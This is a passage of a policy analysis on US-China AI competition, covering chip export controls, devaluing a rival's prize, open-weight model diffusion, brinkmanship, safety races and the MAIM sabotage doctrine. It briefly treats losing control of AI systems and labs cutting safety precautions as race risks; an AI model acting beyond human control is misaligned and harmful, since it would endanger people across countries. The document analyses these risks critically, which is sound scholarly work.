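Lennart Heim, who researches computing power at RAND (not the Jacob Heim of the Taiwan study), warned in January 2025 against concluding that the controls had failed. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he said that the first rules had been badly designed and that DeepSeek reportedly still had 20,000 chips from before the rules were tightened, about as many as the best models of the time needed. He expected the controls to matter more as models needed far more chips, perhaps millions.

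The gap has not clearly widened since then, which counts somewhat against him. But China hasn't had to do without American chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If they did, these models are evidence that the controls leaked, and they don't show that advanced chips are unnecessary.

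Supporters of the controls could no longer use that explanation if the November rule cut off most rented chips, smuggling fell and Chinese models still kept pace through 2027 and 2028. That would mean computing power is a weaker constraint than the policy assumes. A wider gap between American and Chinese models would support the controls, unless it grew only because American companies got better at preventing distillation.

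### How long is the delay?

A simple formula shows how a shortage of computing power can become a delay. Suppose that a model with some particular ability needs an amount of computing power C today. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so each year the same ability needs only 1/g as much. After t years it needs C/gᵗ. A rival that has only C/k can build the model when gᵗ = k, which gives

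t = ln(k) / ln(g).

| Shortfall (k) | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 1.9 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, so even severe shortages cause fairly modest delays. A hundredfold shortfall delays a rival only twice as long as a tenfold one. The rate of efficiency gains matters just as much, and export controls on chips do little to slow it because methods spread through papers and published models.

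At g = 13, a 16-fold shortfall gives a lag of 13 months. The Institute for Progress would expect the same American lead from the country's advantage in computing power if Chinese developers did not train on American outputs. The top row of the table roughly shows the effect of China losing a third of its usable computing power, as it might under the November rule. ChinaTalk estimates the benefit of that rule at six months, which is more than the formula gives at either rate, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

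The formula assumes that the rival never gets more chips. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China's computing power will grow about 1.9 times between 2026 and 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, the effective yearly gain would be 1.9g, and a tenfold shortfall would delay China by about 16 months at g = 3 and under nine months at g = 13.

The formula also leaves out the leader's progress. It gives the time the rival needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and the leader will have moved on by then. Suppose that g = 3, the rival starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power and gets no more, and the leader triples its own each year. The rival reaches the leader's original ability after 2.1 years, but by then its shortfall in computing power has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. Copying, however, could bring the rival's ability closer to the leader's even while its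 shortage of chips got worse.

The fixed delay is the right measure for a government that wants to keep a specific ability from its rival for a while. If an AI model could find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, an extra 11 months might be enough to repair many of them before a hostile government had a similar model. The delay helps much less if nobody makes the repairs. A government that wants to stay ahead indefinitely has to track the moving gap, and one that wants its rival to give up needs evidence that the rival has changed its mind. China's growing investment in chips suggests that the controls have not yet persuaded it to give up.

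## Can devaluing make the prize not worth winning?

Devaluing can work when much of a prize's value lies in something the defender can destroy, give away or make useless. It works badly when the rival wants the prize for its own sake, as China may want Taiwan. In AI, the clearest example of devaluing is the release of open-weight models, which gives everyone something close to what the leader spent billions to build first.

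### Burned cities and sunken ships

When Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812, the Russian army retreated and burned supplies as it went. This hurt the French badly because their armies usually took their food from the country they crossed. General Kutuzov, who took command in August, kept retreating because Napoleon's army was larger but shrinking every day through disease and desertion, as the Hoover Institution explains. By the time Napoleon reached Moscow on 14 September, most of its more than 250,000 residents had left, according to Smithsonian magazine's *To Strike Fear Into Napoleon’s Occupying Army*. A four-day fire then destroyed about 70 per cent of the city's houses. Napoleon waited five weeks for Tsar Alexander to offer peace, then went home without an offer, losing most of his remaining army on the way.

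Burning the countryside was mainly denial, since a starving army could not force Russia to make peace. The fire in Moscow was closer to devaluing. Napoleon took the city, but it was a poor place to spend the winter, and holding it didn't bring the tsar to terms. Neither measure prevented the invasion, although Alexander had told the French ambassador in 1811 that he would sooner retreat to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, than give up territory. The policy was also hard on Russia. RealClearHistory's *How Russia Defeated Napoleon’s Grande Armée* (2025) describes how public and elite anger at the retreat nearly made Kutuzov abandon it.

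The French navy did something similar at Toulon on 27 November 1942. German troops were occupying southern France after the Allied landings in North Africa, and they wanted the fleet in Toulon harbour. French crews sank 77 vessels, including three battleships and seven cruisers. Germany captured three disarmed destroyers, four badly damaged submarines and some small ships. Germany had occupied the south mainly to guard the Mediterranean coast, so failing to capture the fleet gave it no reason to leave.

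French leaders had promised Britain in 1940 that Germany would never get these ships. Britain didn't trust the promise and attacked part of the fleet in Algeria that July, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors. The French did keep the promise, but nobody could have known that in advance. A defender who wants to prevent an attack by devaluing the prize has the same difficulty, because the attacker must believe beforehand that it will be gone.

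### The broken nest

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used in 2020, so destroying the factories would cripple its technology companies in the middle of a war.

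The proposal assumes that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so it doesn't rely on denial. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the engineers who run them. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't support Taiwanese independence, so that China gives up less by leaving Taiwan alone. Sweden made a comparable threat about its iron mines during the Second World War, when Germany needed the ore.

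McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment and do not use the word "devaluing", but their stated goal is to make Taiwan "unwantable". The word echoes Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that the island was not worth having at the time. Their plan combines devaluing with cost imposition. Destroying the factories would remove a windfall that China might have gained. The loss of chips that China already buys and the proposed missile attacks on chip factories in mainland China would impose costs.

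The most serious objection is that China wants Taiwan for political reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing would be just as determined to take Taiwan if it were a poor farming society. Cliff (2022), in a podcast about the article, adds that China already enjoys nearly all the material benefits of unification through trade and travel, so the remaining benefits are almost entirely symbolic. A Chinese leader who took Taiwan could expect to be remembered as a national hero even if TSMC's factories were destroyed.

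McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that the chip industry can affect China's decision even if China's reasons are older than the industry. He cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC. That is some evidence that people in China see the factories as part of the prize, but it doesn't show how large a part. In the earlier model of a rival's decision, with a prize worth 100 and the other starting values unchanged, the rival stops only when the prize falls to about 67. If the factories accounted for only 10 of the 100, destroying them would not stop the rival, because they would have to account for about a third.

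Taiwan would also bear much of the damage. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, put the loss to the world economy at $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway. But Eric Chan of the US Air Force argues that this weakens the proposal, because if war would already ruin much of China's trade, also losing the chip factories may hardly affect Beijing's decision. Cliff largely agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, although he thinks any added loss helps a little.

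Taiwan might also not carry out the threat. Once Chinese troops had landed, deterrence would have failed, and the government would gain very little by wrecking the country's most valuable industry. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister said its forces would not tolerate an American attempt to bomb the factories, as TechSpot reported. Even talking about the idea can help Beijing, which has used it to tell Taiwanese people that Washington regards them as expendable.

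A less destructive method may be more believable. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the machines it had supplied to TSMC. McKinney thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible, since the decision would not be Taiwan's alone. But China might be able to block the signal by cutting the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. Some critics think sabotage is unnecessary, since the factories would stop working without American and allied parts. McKinney doubts they would stay idle, because Chinese engineers have already found ways to get more out of older machines.

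McKinney claims only an improvement "on the margin". He also sees a conflict with American export controls. The fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it would lose if the factories stopped, so the controls may weaken the threat to destroy them. If Chinese efforts to replace those chips failed, seizing TSMC could even become more attractive, which would make the threat more necessary.

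### Giving away the leader's advantage

A lead in AI can lose value without anyone destroying anything. If many companies can download a model nearly as good as the leader's, the leader has less time to charge for something nobody else offers.

Suppose a model costs 60 to build and being ahead is worth 10 a month. A 12-month lead brings in 120, for a profit of 60. If an equally good open-weight model appears after four months, the lead brings in only 40, and the company loses 20. The company needs a six-month lead to break even, so if it expected only four months, it would do better to wait and use someone else's model.

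In practice, a leader keeps some revenue after a free model appears, because some customers trust the supplier or don't want the trouble of switching. If the company in the example kept earning 3 a month for the remaining eight months of the year, it would take in 64 in total and make a small profit. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, so whether leading is profitable may depend heavily on what the leader can still earn after the followers catch up.

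The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes this danger to American companies. It expects them to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power, which makes sense only if new models earn enough to pay for it. The article argues that Chinese open-weight models undermine this investment, partly through theft, and that companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase now use them.

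The Republican chairs of two House committees made a related complaint in a report on 20 November 2026. According to The Record, they found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

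These examples show that well-known companies use the models, but not how much money American developers have lost. Developers lose no revenue when a startup that would never have paid for a closed model downloads a free one. The $700 billion in spending also suggests that the prize is still considered valuable. If diffusion were working as a theory of victory, American developers would be cutting their budgets for new models, or investors would be refusing to fund them, because they expected the period of exclusivity to be too short.

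The House chairs' remedy, American open-weight models, would not restore that exclusivity. American companies could use these models instead of Chinese ones, which might reduce the security risk, but the models would also shorten the time that OpenAI or Anthropic could charge a premium.

### Why do companies release their models?

A company can devalue a competitor's lead without intending to help its country. Alibaba, for example, has an interest in selling cloud services, and Meta had a similar reason for releasing its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to AI, so giving models away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Companies that are behind also lose less by giving up exclusivity, and they can reach foreign customers quickly by offering free downloads. Because American export controls have left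 Chinese companies short of chips, they may also be glad when customers run the models on their own machines.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that many of these models run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the use of excellent open-source models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

Some writers see a national strategy as well. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that giving models away may be "very good geopolitics", because China gains influence when companies in Brazil, India or Europe build on its technology. That influence would benefit China, but it is separate from devaluing, since China could gain it through widespread use even if American developers stayed profitable. China could also hurt those developers' profits without gaining influence, if users felt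 no tie to the models' makers.

The Chinese government seems to favour open releases, since its proposed export controls would give them simpler licensing. But Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. If the government were running a national campaign to destroy the value of American models, it would presumably have wanted the flagship to be free. One release is weak evidence, but it fits the commercial explanation better. If the main motive is commercial, Chinese companies may stop releasing weights once their models are good enough to sell.

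American developers lose the same exclusivity whatever the motive for releasing models, but the motive matters more for policy. Washington could perhaps negotiate with Beijing over a state strategy, whereas companies that release models for commercial reasons would respond to customers and prices.

Diffusion also does little to reduce the value of a prize the leader never planned to sell, such as secret flaws its intelligence agencies find in a rival's software. And if AI research became fast enough for a short lead to be decisive, a free copy of an older model would not protect rivals.

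### Arming everyone else

Open release gives the same model to criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. A developer can't recall the weights once people have copied them, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the lack of guardrails on Kimi K3 and similar models is one of the features that have alarmed security officials. Unlike burning a granary, which hurt only the Russians and the French, releasing a dangerous model can hurt people in countries outside the competition.

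Moonshot tried to limit this harm in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. But the earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders get the model too. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares open models to the open-source software on which much of the web runs, where many outsiders can find and fix mistakes. This argument is good for ordinary software flaws but weaker for a model that helps people build weapons, because volunteers can't repair the human body as they would a program. Even in software, a hospital or water company has to install every repair, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

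A government considering diffusion as a strategy should therefore assess each ability separately. Releasing a translation model can reduce a rival's profits at little risk, but releasing a model that can design a pathogen could let third parties do more damage than any rival's lead would have done.

### Making a rival's lead less useful

Resilience can also reduce the value of a lead, without giving anyone else a better model. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject an all-out race to AGI that is justified by the belief that the first country to get there will have a lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to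 keep as many options as possible afterwards, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

The name "AGI Rideout" recalls the nuclear idea of riding out a surprise attack with enough forces left to retaliate, so that the enemy gains much less by striking first. The strategy would apply the same thinking to AGI by reducing how much a country gains from getting it first.

Frelinger and Mueller's summary does not use the word "devaluing", and whether the term fits depends on the rival's objective. If the rival wants to shut down the American power grid and better defences stop it, that is denial. Devaluing would be the right term if the rival wants to get AGI first and succeeds, but can do less with AGI because the grid is secure.

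Defensive acceleration has a similar effect. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023 as a way to steer technology towards protection, including better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics. A rival would gain less from an AI that finds software flaws if AI had already helped defenders repair most of them. Calling defensive acceleration a form of devaluing is an interpretation, since Buterin was not offering a plan for beating China.

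Ji and Lohn (2026) favour this kind of preparation in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*. They argue that blocking access to advanced models is not a sustainable answer to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and call for a long-term national cybersecurity strategy led by the federal government. Good cyber defences would reduce the danger from criminals with open-weight models as well as from governments with better closed ones. Lohn also wrote CSET's list of six theories.

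Resilience avoids several weaknesses of the broken nest. The defender improves its own infrastructure instead of threatening to destroy it. The improvements are useful even if the rival ignores them, and they don't depend on a promise that a government might break under pressure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, adds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones, since harm from accidents and misuse reduces a country's net benefit from AI.

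Resilience can remove only part of a lead's value. Suppose a lead is worth 100 to a rival, with 60 coming from military and cyber power and 40 from economic growth. Defences that halved the military part would reduce the lead's value to 70. In the earlier model, the rival would still continue, because continuing would be worth 12 and stopping only 10. Defences that removed two-thirds of the military part would reduce the lead's value to 60, and the rival would stop. If most of the value were economic, even perfect defences might not be enough to make the rival stop.

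Defenders also have to finish before the leader can use its new abilities, and a new model might find a kind of attack that nobody had planned for. Governments can test their defenses by letting their best models attack protected copies of important systems, but they can't test against models that don't exist yet.

Chinese leaders might also misread stronger American defences as preparation for war, because a country that could survive retaliation would find it safer to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Some defences are easier to share than others. If the United States gave China security fixes for software that both countries use, both would have less to fear from the other's lead, though American intelligence agencies would lose some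 ways into Chinese computers.

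## Can brinkmanship win by accepting more risk?

Brinkmanship can win when the rival is less willing to run a shared risk and can end the danger by giving way. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 roughly fits this. In AI, threats to sabotage a rival's project could lead to a similar crisis. The risk of losing control of an AI system is much less useful for brinkmanship, because nobody can measure it well and it may continue after one side stops.

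### Threats that leave something to chance

A government's threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy both countries. Ellsberg (1968) argues in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that most threats have this weakness to a lesser degree, since punishing someone usually harms the punisher too.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a way around the problem, which he calls a threat that leaves something to chance. A government can start something that might get out of hand, so that its rival faces a risk of war even if nobody decides to fight one. Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat, but will have a reason to row if the first starts rocking the boat.

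Brinkmanship has to create real danger. A government has to do something that makes everyone less sure that events are under control, such as fighting a limited war or introducing new weapons into one. It can't simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Schelling saw Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some daily chance of setting off a general war.

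His ideal device is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a small, known chance of starting a total war. Its owner can't stop it until the rival complies, so the rival doesn't have to believe the owner would ever choose war. The daily chance has to be small because the rival needs time to comply. A small chance also limits the damage if the owner has misjudged the rival, or if the rival can't stop its own forces in time. In either case, someone who had threatened certain war would have to start it or lose credibility, while someone who had threatened a one-in-twenty chance would still have a 95% chance of avoiding it.

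### How much risk will a side bear?

Suppose a side gets W if it wins, L if it yields and D if there is a disaster. (D is a payoff here, so it is a negative number, unlike the loss called D in the earlier model of a rival's decision.) If the side stands firm, there is a chance q of disaster, and otherwise the rival gives way. Standing firm is better than yielding when

(1 − q)W + qD > L,

which rearranges to

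q < (W − L) / (W − D).

The right-hand expression is the greatest risk a side will bear. With W = 100 and D = −300, a side that gets 20 by yielding will bear a risk of up to 80/400, or 20 per cent. A side that gets 60 by yielding will bear up to 10 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, the side with the better alternative gives in and the other doesn't.

With these numbers, shared risk can also be credible. The side that gets 20 by yielding would get −300 by deliberately starting a war, so nobody should believe it would start one. But running a 15 per cent risk of war is worth 85 − 45 = 40 if the rival then gives way, which is better than yielding.

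| Value of yielding (L) | Greatest risk the side will bear |
|---|---|
| 60 | 10% |
| 20 | 20% |
| −100 | 50% |
| −200 | 75% |
| −300 | 100% |

Brinkmanship won't work on a leader who thinks yielding would be as bad as the disaster it threatens, because that leader will bear almost any risk.

The formula probably overstates the risk most sides will accept, because it assumes that the rival always yields if there is no disaster. Suppose the rival yields only half the time, and the side itself gives in the other half and gets 20. Avoiding disaster is then worth 60 on average instead of 100, and the greatest risk the side will accept falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

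Risk also builds up over time. Schelling considers imposing a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for every week the enemy fails to comply. If a side expects its rival to hold out for another 15 weeks, it faces a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent. If it will accept at most 10 per cent, it should give in at once. The weeks it has already survived make no difference, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette, as Schelling points out, doesn't show that the game is safe.

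A side can also win by making it easier for the rival to yield. *Building U.S. Responses to Russia's Threats to Use Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Langeland, Vassalo and colleagues, 2023) recommends persuading Russia that it would be better off backing down than escalating. This raises L, Russia's payoff from backing down, so Russia will bear less risk. The paper also recommends that Washington show that its own stakes are high and that a conflict would harm Russia more.

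### Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and that the American navy would stop ships from bringing more weapons. The blockade couldn't remove the missiles already on the island, but it created a danger that ships might fire on each other and start a larger war, while leaving Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down.

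On 27 October Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

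The formula helps to explain why the promises mattered. To use invented values, if the risk of war was 15 per cent and withdrawing with nothing in return was worth 20 to Khrushchev, he would have stood firm. If the promises made withdrawal worth 60, he would have given way at the same risk. Kennedy reportedly thought the real chance of war was higher, between one in three and even. With the payoffs in the table, a leader would accept a one-in-three risk only if yielding was worth less than about −33.

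*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is worst for both. The model is two-sided, unlike those in previous studies of the crisis. That seems right, since Kennedy was under pressure too and gave up something he would rather have kept.

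Shared risk puts pressure only on leaders who know about it. Kennedy didn't know about the submarine's torpedo, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. These weapons made war more likely without giving him any extra reason to compromise. Heim and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict as cases in which leaders struggled to understand what their adversary would tolerate.

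### Does nuclear advantage win crises?

The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962. Two studies published in January 2013 disagree about how much an advantage like that helps.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covers 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and finds that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, after controlling for conventional forces and for the kinds of crises that states get into. Writing about the study online, Kroenig (2013) says it combines two older explanations, one based on nuclear superiority and the other on willingness to run risks. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. For example, if superiority raised D from −300 to −220, a side that got 20 by yielding would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

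A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that the side with nuclear superiority is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. That is a very large effect to infer from a small sample. The 52 dyads come from only 20 crises, and each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 compellent threats (demands for a change in behaviour) made between 1918 and 2001, according to CNAS (2014). They found that nuclear superiority did not make these threats more likely to succeed, as Higgins explains in *Survivability Not Superiority*. Higgins also reran Kroenig's analysis to see how sensitive it was to Kroenig's choices. The paper's title suggests that what matters may instead be having weapons that can survive an attack, however many the other side has.

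Both findings could be true. Kroenig studies which state got its way in crises between two nuclear powers, and a state can get its way by keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann study whether demands worked, including demands on countries without nuclear weapons. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different crises follow different logics, so it is unsurprising that results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

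Another study, *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, finds that a larger arsenal does not make nuclear-armed opponents less likely to start a crisis. This counts somewhat against Kroenig, since opponents who expected to lose should have started fewer crises. Nuclear superiority may help a country in a crisis that has already begun, but the evidence that it can extract concessions is weak.

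If Kroenig is right, a lead in AI would help in a contest of risk only by making the disaster less bad for the leading country. Better missile defences might do that in a nuclear crisis. But if the disaster were an AI system that nobody could control, the leading country would suffer as badly as its rival.

### Cutting precautions to stay ahead

In a safety race, each side takes fewer precautions so that it can finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precaution builds powerful AI first, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of precaution. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures how much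 the teams dislike losing to each other.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by d and takes precautions s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just under s − d. Its payoff is then about s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s is greater than d/e, so the leader can take precautions only up to d/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

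With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, meaning the follower thinks losing is as bad as disaster, the leader's precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.4, precautions rise to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, the leader can take full precautions and there is no risk. The model is very simple and its percentages are not forecasts, but it explains why a close race between hostile rivals is dangerous. Surprisingly, teams may also take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

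Later work considers more kinds of risk. In a mathematical model from RAND, countries decide whether to accelerate by comparing the perceived benefits of being first with the perceived risks, including loss of control of AGI, misuse and war between great powers. Jackson's point about the harm from accidents and misuse suggests that even a selfish competitor may not gain by cutting precautions. This is a good argument about accidents a country can recover from, but it doesn't help much if a single mistake could be fatal or if leaders think the first country to finish will win everything.

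Anthropic describes two scenarios for competition with China up to 2028, and thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if democracies are well ahead. This fits the model, in which a larger lead leaves more room for precautions. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take those precautions, as companies do when they delay a release to fix a problem. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in American companies being ahead.

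In a safety race, as in brinkmanship, both sides share the danger and the side that takes more risk may win. But racers accept risk as a side effect of moving faster, while brinkmanship uses visible risk to pressure a rival into backing down. A company that skips its safety tests therefore finishes sooner even if its rival never finds out. A safety race becomes brinkmanship only when one side wants its rival to see the danger and drop out.

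### The case for MAIM

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a more deliberate use of threats. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

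Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence and controls it would have its rivals at its mercy, while a state that loses control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project either way. The argument also assumes that they can stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide or defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. On this argument, a state that understands its rivals' motive and ability to stop the project should not attempt it. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that governments should make that position more stable.

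Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three premises about China and the United States, and gives a probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

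Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM works as described. The figures are personal judgements. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The exercise mainly shows how much the theory requires, since even if each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the combined chance would be only 51 per cent.

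### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a rival would see the danger in time. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so an American success might surprise them. Even good spies who found out what a project was doing would still have to guess what its results would mean. Delaney replies that AI would probably improve over months or years rather than overnight, and that American companies may not be able to keep spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to rely on spying alone, so they also suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

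Red lines are also harder to draw for AI than for a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event, because nobody can point to the moment when an AI project becomes an intolerable threat. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open sabotage and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. One reply in Delaney's essay is that a vague line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is presumably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. Small attacks could also show where the line is before anyone made a large one.

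A drawback of that second reply is that if China has to attack to show where its red line is, deterrence has already failed at least once, and the United States may misread the attack.

The objection about escalation is the most serious. Data centres are closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so Washington might treat an attack on one as an attack on the country. China might foresee this and do nothing, or it might attack and set off a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and relying on cyberattacks rather than missiles. They also want each side to understand in advance what the other might do, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They think these measures could limit a conflict to disabling AI projects.

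The other hope is that the United States would lose less by backing down than China would. In the table, a Chinese government that valued yielding at −200 would accept a risk of up to 75 per cent, while an American government that valued a negotiated slowdown at 60 would accept only up to 10 per cent. Delaney thinks a world where both countries remain powerful could meet most American objectives. But American leaders might believe that China would break the agreement and get superintelligence first. Yielding would then look nearly as bad to them as it does to Chinese leaders, and both sides might keep going. China would need to slow its own projects too, to give the United States some assurance that backing down was safe.

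The theory also requires leaders to be frightened enough to act, and that fear is itself dangerous. RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that leaders are most likely to launch a preventive attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect fast change and a lasting benefit from being first.

### Is MAIM brinkmanship or denial?

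*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear MAD, but the two threats work differently. Under MAD, a country responds to a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker, which punishes the attack but doesn't undo it. MAIM relies on denial, because a country stops an AI project before it is finished. Covert sabotage also wouldn't be suicidal for the country that carried it out, so threatening it is more credible than threatening nuclear war.

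How much brinkmanship MAIM needs depends on how well sabotage works. In the earlier model of a rival's decision, halving the rival's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent was enough to make it stop, with no extra danger of war. If the threat of sabotage cut that chance only to 55 per cent, continuing would still be worth 25 and stopping only 10. To work, the threat would also have to raise the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to more than 12.5 per cent.

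MAIM is therefore mainly denial at the bottom of the escalation ladder. It becomes brinkmanship if quiet sabotage fails and a state begins attacks that could lead to war. Many of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as remote data centres and better cyberattacks, would keep it closer to denial. Making American companies' computers much harder to hack might push it towards brinkmanship by leaving China with only the more dangerous options. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might for this reason oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, though weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

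If a country only delays its rival's project, it has to keep attacking, and every attack brings a new risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff shouldn't last for decades, and hope states will use the time to agree on ways to check each other's projects.

### Can leaders see and adjust the risk?

Leaders in a nuclear crisis usually know whether they are making war more or less likely when they send ships or recall them, or put bombers on alert or stand them down. They can still be badly wrong, as Kennedy was about the weapons in Cuba. Leaders in a crisis over sabotage would usually know this too, but cyberattacks would make the risk harder to judge because the victim may not know who was responsible or may mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

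The chance of losing control of an AI system is much harder to judge. Researchers disagree widely about it, and a project that has avoided disaster so far may have been safe or lucky. Brinkmanship also depends on what the rival believes. According to Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. If China took more risks with its AI to frighten him into slowing down, it would probably fail, however great the real danger.

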